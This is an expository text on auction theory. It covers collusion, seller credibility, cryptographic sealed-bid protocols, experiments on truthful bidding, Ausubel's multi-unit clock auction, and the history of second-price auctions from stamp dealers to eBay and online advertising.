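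Suppose the prices are 4, 6 and 8, and the three firms' first units cost 3, 5 and 9. The third firm leaves at 8. The buyer then offers 6 to the other two, who accept and supply as much as they want. To keep the price at 8, the third firm would have to stay and supply a unit at a loss of 1. The other two could afford to compensate it, so the rule protects the buyer only if the firms can't pay each other.

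The extra prices may not benefit the buyer. If the firms' costs are independent draws from the same distribution and she values every unit equally, some fixed price is at least as good for her on average.

Hagen cites research showing that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule can resist collusion if each agent belongs to one fixed group and the designer asks agents to report their groups as well as their values. He also notes that a designer might do better by tolerating some collusion than by adopting a rule rigid enough to prevent it all.

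### Can bidders trust the seller?

Bidders have no reason to lie under the Vickrey rule, but the seller does. If the highest bid in a sealed second-price auction is $100 and the next is $60, the seller can claim that the second bid was $99. The winner can't tell, because an honest seller would also charge $99 if someone had bid that much. When winners pay their own bids, the seller has nothing to misreport, and Vickrey called such auctions "automatically self-policing."

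Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, turned this concern into a formal condition. They assume that the seller communicates with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. An auction is credible if the seller can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. They considered auctions of one object that maximize average revenue and charge only the winner, assuming that values are independent draws from the same regular distribution. Each standard auction, with the best reserve price, has two of three desirable properties:

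| Auction | Sealed bids, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No auction in this class has all three properties. A strategy-proof auction has to base the winner's price on the other bids, and a seller who has already collected every bid can misreport those other bids to the winner.

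In an ascending auction, the seller does not learn the most the winner would pay. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the reserve is 50, and only one bidder remains when the price reaches 60. The seller can sell at 60. If she instead fakes a rival's bids up to 70, the remaining bidder stays with probability 3/4, so she earns 52.50 on average. At any price above the best reserve, the risk of losing the sale outweighs the chance of a higher price.

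This result assumes that bidders know enough about the seller to predict what she would do. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) showed in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows what the object costs her, even the best first-price auction is not credible, though an ascending auction can still be.

Cryptography can keep an auction both sealed-bid and strategy-proof. Each bidder first sends the seller an encrypted bid that they can't change later, and the seller forwards all the encrypted bids to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids. Because all the bids were fixed before any were revealed, the seller can't invent a bid of $99 after seeing one of $100.

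The seller could still submit many fake bids at the start, at every price from $1 to $200, and reveal only those below $100. The protocol therefore requires a deposit with each bid, and anyone who doesn't reveal a bid loses the deposit on it. Lost deposits can't go to the seller, because she would get back the deposits on her own fake bids. Computer scientists proved in 2020 that a two-round auction of this kind can be strategy-proof and credible and earn the maximum revenue if the distribution of bidders' values has a monotone hazard rate. The result does not extend to every regular distribution.

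### Do people bid their values?

Under a strategy-proof rule, bidders can't do better than bid truthfully, but they may not realize this. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that prices in their experimental second-price auctions averaged about 11% above what truthful bids would have produced. In a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, about six in ten bids were above the bidder's value, and fewer than one in ten were below it.

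One reason may be that overbidding rarely costs the bidder money. If the agent with value 8 bids 9, she loses money only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 9. Otherwise she gets the same result as if she had bid 8.

People also make this kind of mistake when they have no human rivals. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave subjects a card worth exactly $2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept. The experimenters then drew a price at random and bought the card at that price if it was at least what the subject had asked for. Naming $2 was the best strategy, but five out of six subjects named something else on their first attempt.

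Li (2017) explained why an ascending auction might be easier, using obvious strategy-proofness, which compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a lie. For the agent with value 8 in a sealed second-price auction for one unit, the worst result of bidding 8 is winning nothing, and the best result of bidding 11 is winning the unit for free. To see that 8 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

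In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the unit at 8 only has to decide whether to stay as the price rises. At a price of 5, leaving gives her zero, and staying can't give her less if she plans to leave at 8. Above 8, leaving gives her zero, and staying can't give her more. Li found that subjects followed the dominant strategy more often in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. He found a similar difference when subjects chose objects. They reached the outcome of honest play in 93% of games when they picked in turn, which is obviously strategy-proof, but in 64% when they submitted rankings in advance.

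Later experiments suggest that obviousness explains only part of the difference between the auctions. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated Li's experiment and added formats between the sealed-bid and clock auctions. In one, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock determine the result. Like an ordinary sealed auction, this format is not obviously strategy-proof, but it removed about half of the gap in deviations from truthful bidding. Letting subjects decide while the clock was running removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when their rivals left accounted for almost 40%, although that information should not affect anyone's decision.

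Zhang (2026) proposes in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that a clock helps because it leads people to compare neighboring bids. Suppose bids must be in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder values an object at $3.50. Bids of $4 and $5 have different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4. The $5 bid then wins at a loss of 50 cents, so $4 is better. A bid of $4 is also better than $3, because their results differ only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, and the $4 bid then wins at a gain of 50 cents. From any starting point, a bidder who keeps moving to a better neighboring bid ends up at $4.

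In a rising-clock auction, the bidder makes these comparisons one at a time, deciding at each price whether to go one step further. Zhang proved that a bidder can also find the best strategy under the multi-unit Vickrey rule by changing one bid by one step at a time. For example, raising the bid for a second unit from $4 to $5 matters only if the listed price of that unit is exactly $4.

This account fits another experiment, in which researchers told bidders that their rivals' bids would set the price and that their own bid would determine only whether they bought at that price. The explanation was correct, but it did not make bidding more truthful. The researchers did not ask bidders to compare one bid with the next.

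But subjects in the sealed auction with a clock may have learned from watching what happened to their bids. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. His theory also doesn't predict that people will bid too much rather than too little.

### A clock for several units

Lawrence Ausubel designed an ascending version of the multi-unit Vickrey rule in 2004. As the price rises, bidders state how many units they want and may never increase that number. A bidder "clinches" a unit as soon as the other bidders' demand has fallen enough to guarantee that the bidder will win it, and pays the current price for it.

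In Example 2, three units are for sale, and each bidder stops wanting a unit when the price reaches its marginal value:

| Price | A wants | B wants | C wants | Units clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A clinches one |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A clinches another, B clinches one |

At a price of 4, B and C together want only two of the three units, so A is sure of one and buys it for 4. At 6, C leaves and B wants only one unit, which leaves two for A, so A buys a second for 6. A wants two units, which leaves one for B, who buys it for 6. A pays 10 in total and B pays 6, the same as under the sealed Vickrey rule.

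In Ausubel's auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy if bidders see only the price, but not if they can also see each other's demand. A rival might decide to keep bidding for as long as another bidder asks for two units, which would give that bidder a reason to ask for one. Honesty is then best only if the others are honest too. Even so, Kagel and Levin found in 2009 that bids were closer to true values when subjects could see their rivals reduce demand than in either the sealed Vickrey auction or Ausubel's auction without this information.

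Zhang notes that Ausubel's auction is not obviously strategy-proof for bidders who want two or more units. In Example 2, A should keep asking for two units at a price of 3.50, but might win nothing if the others keep bidding. That is worse than the best possible result of asking for only one unit, which is that the others leave at once and A gets it for 3.50, a gain of 6.50. This problem does not arise with a single unit for sale, because the only alternative to staying is to leave with nothing.

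It also doesn't arise when units are identical and each agent wants only one. The seller can raise the price until the number of agents remaining equals the number of units. In Example 1, this happens at a price of 6. This procedure is efficient and obviously strategy-proof.

When bidders want several units, requiring obvious strategy-proofness can greatly reduce the total value that a rule guarantees. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, considered bidders who each need a certain number of units and have no use for fewer. The seller knows neither that number nor its value to the bidder. Suppose an obviously strategy-proof rule does not randomize, never leaves an honest bidder worse off and pays no subsidies. With m units and n bidders, it can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best total value, where k is the smaller of m and n.

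A seller can achieve this guarantee by auctioning all the units as a single bundle. With three units and three bidders, the guarantee is only a third of the maximum total value, although the loss is often smaller than two-thirds. In Example 2, A wins the bundle, which gives a total value of 19 out of a possible 26.

Ron's theorem for identical units does not cover the bidders in Example 2, whose marginal values fall. In 2017, researchers found an obviously strategy-proof auction for such bidders, but the share of total value it guarantees shrinks as the number of bidders grows. They also reported that no such auction can guarantee more than about 71% of total value. When Ron wrote in 2023, nobody knew whether one could guarantee a fixed share regardless of the number of bidders.

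When the units differ, Ron's limit of 1/k applies even if each bidder wants only one unit or values each unit independently of the others they get. In both cases, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is strategy-proof, achieves the maximum total value and is easy to compute.

### Stamps and eBay

The second-price auction is older than Vickrey's paper. In the 1870s, stamp collectors who could not attend an auction in New York could bid by mail. If the dealer William P. Brown received mail bids of 20 and 25 cents for a lot, bidding would start at 21 cents, and the higher mail bidder would win at that price unless someone in the room offered more.

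*Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the first auction that accepted only sealed bids and based the price on the second-highest bid to 1893, when Wainwright & Lewis, a firm in Northampton, Massachusetts, held one. Brown adopted the rule in 1897 and told customers that if the best bids for a lot were $10 and $2, the higher bidder would get it for $2.10, as if all the bidders had been in the same room. By 1961, several hundred stamp companies had probably used the rule.

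Stamp auctions also show that bidders have reason to worry about cheating. Jeff Purser, who ran auctions in Connecticut in the 1980s, promised to charge mail bidders only slightly more than the next-highest bid. In one sale, he charged a trusting elderly customer the full bid on every lot because a bank loan was due. After his wife objected, Purser corrected the invoices, and he later left the business. Herbert Trenchard, a longtime collector, told Lucking-Reiley that he bid cautiously in such sales. An unusually high bid might also lead the dealer to realize that a stamp was undervalued and withdraw it.

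Bidders may also fear what other people could learn from an honest bid. If a company bids 10 for a contract and wins it for 6, its suppliers and workers can see that it could pay them more. Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn suggested in 1990 that this fear and the fear of cheating explain why Vickrey auctions are rare.

The online auction site eBay made cheating by the auctioneer less tempting and easier to detect. Its proxy system accepts a bidder's maximum and raises the bid only as far as necessary, so the price depends on the second-highest bidder's maximum. In 1998, Lucking-Reiley offered up to $800 for some software and paid $550. At the time, eBay published the losing bidders' maximum bids and email addresses, so bidders could check the price. It also charged a commission of 5% or less, compared with about 25% at traditional auction houses, so it had less to gain from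 inflating prices.

Sealed second-price auctions are still in use. For example, Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, uses one to sell access to an express lane (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026, *Open vs. Sealed*).

### Online advertising

The largest use of second-price auctions was in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can auction the space for a display ad before the page finishes loading. For years, most exchanges charged the winner the second-highest bid. Facebook used the more general Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule for ads on its own site.

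Advertisers could rarely check the prices they paid. In 2017 the trade publication Digiday reported that some companies selling ad space raised the minimum price after seeing the bids. An advertiser who bid $10 when the next bid was $4 might then pay $9. According to the report, the practice continued because neither the websites nor the advertisers had all the data needed to detect it.

Websites had also begun to offer the same space through several exchanges at once. Suppose that one exchange receives bids of 10 and 4, and another receives bids of 6 and 5. If both run second-price auctions and pass on the resulting prices, the website receives offers of 4 and 5. The space goes to the advertiser who bid 6, although someone else bid 10. If winners pay their own bids, the exchanges can pass on 10 and 6.

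Several ad exchanges switched to first-price auctions in 2017 and 2018, and Google Ad Manager, which sells ad space for other companies' websites, followed in 2019. Google said a single first-price auction would reduce complexity and create a fair and transparent market. Its auctions for ads on Google Search and YouTube did not change.

The switch fits Akbarpour and Li's result. An exchange has only milliseconds to sell an ad, too little time for the many rounds of an ascending auction, so it has to choose between a rule under which advertisers can safely bid their true values and one that it has no reason to break. In a first-price auction, advertisers no longer need to worry that the exchange has invented a second bid, but they have to estimate their rivals' bids to decide how far below their own values to bid.
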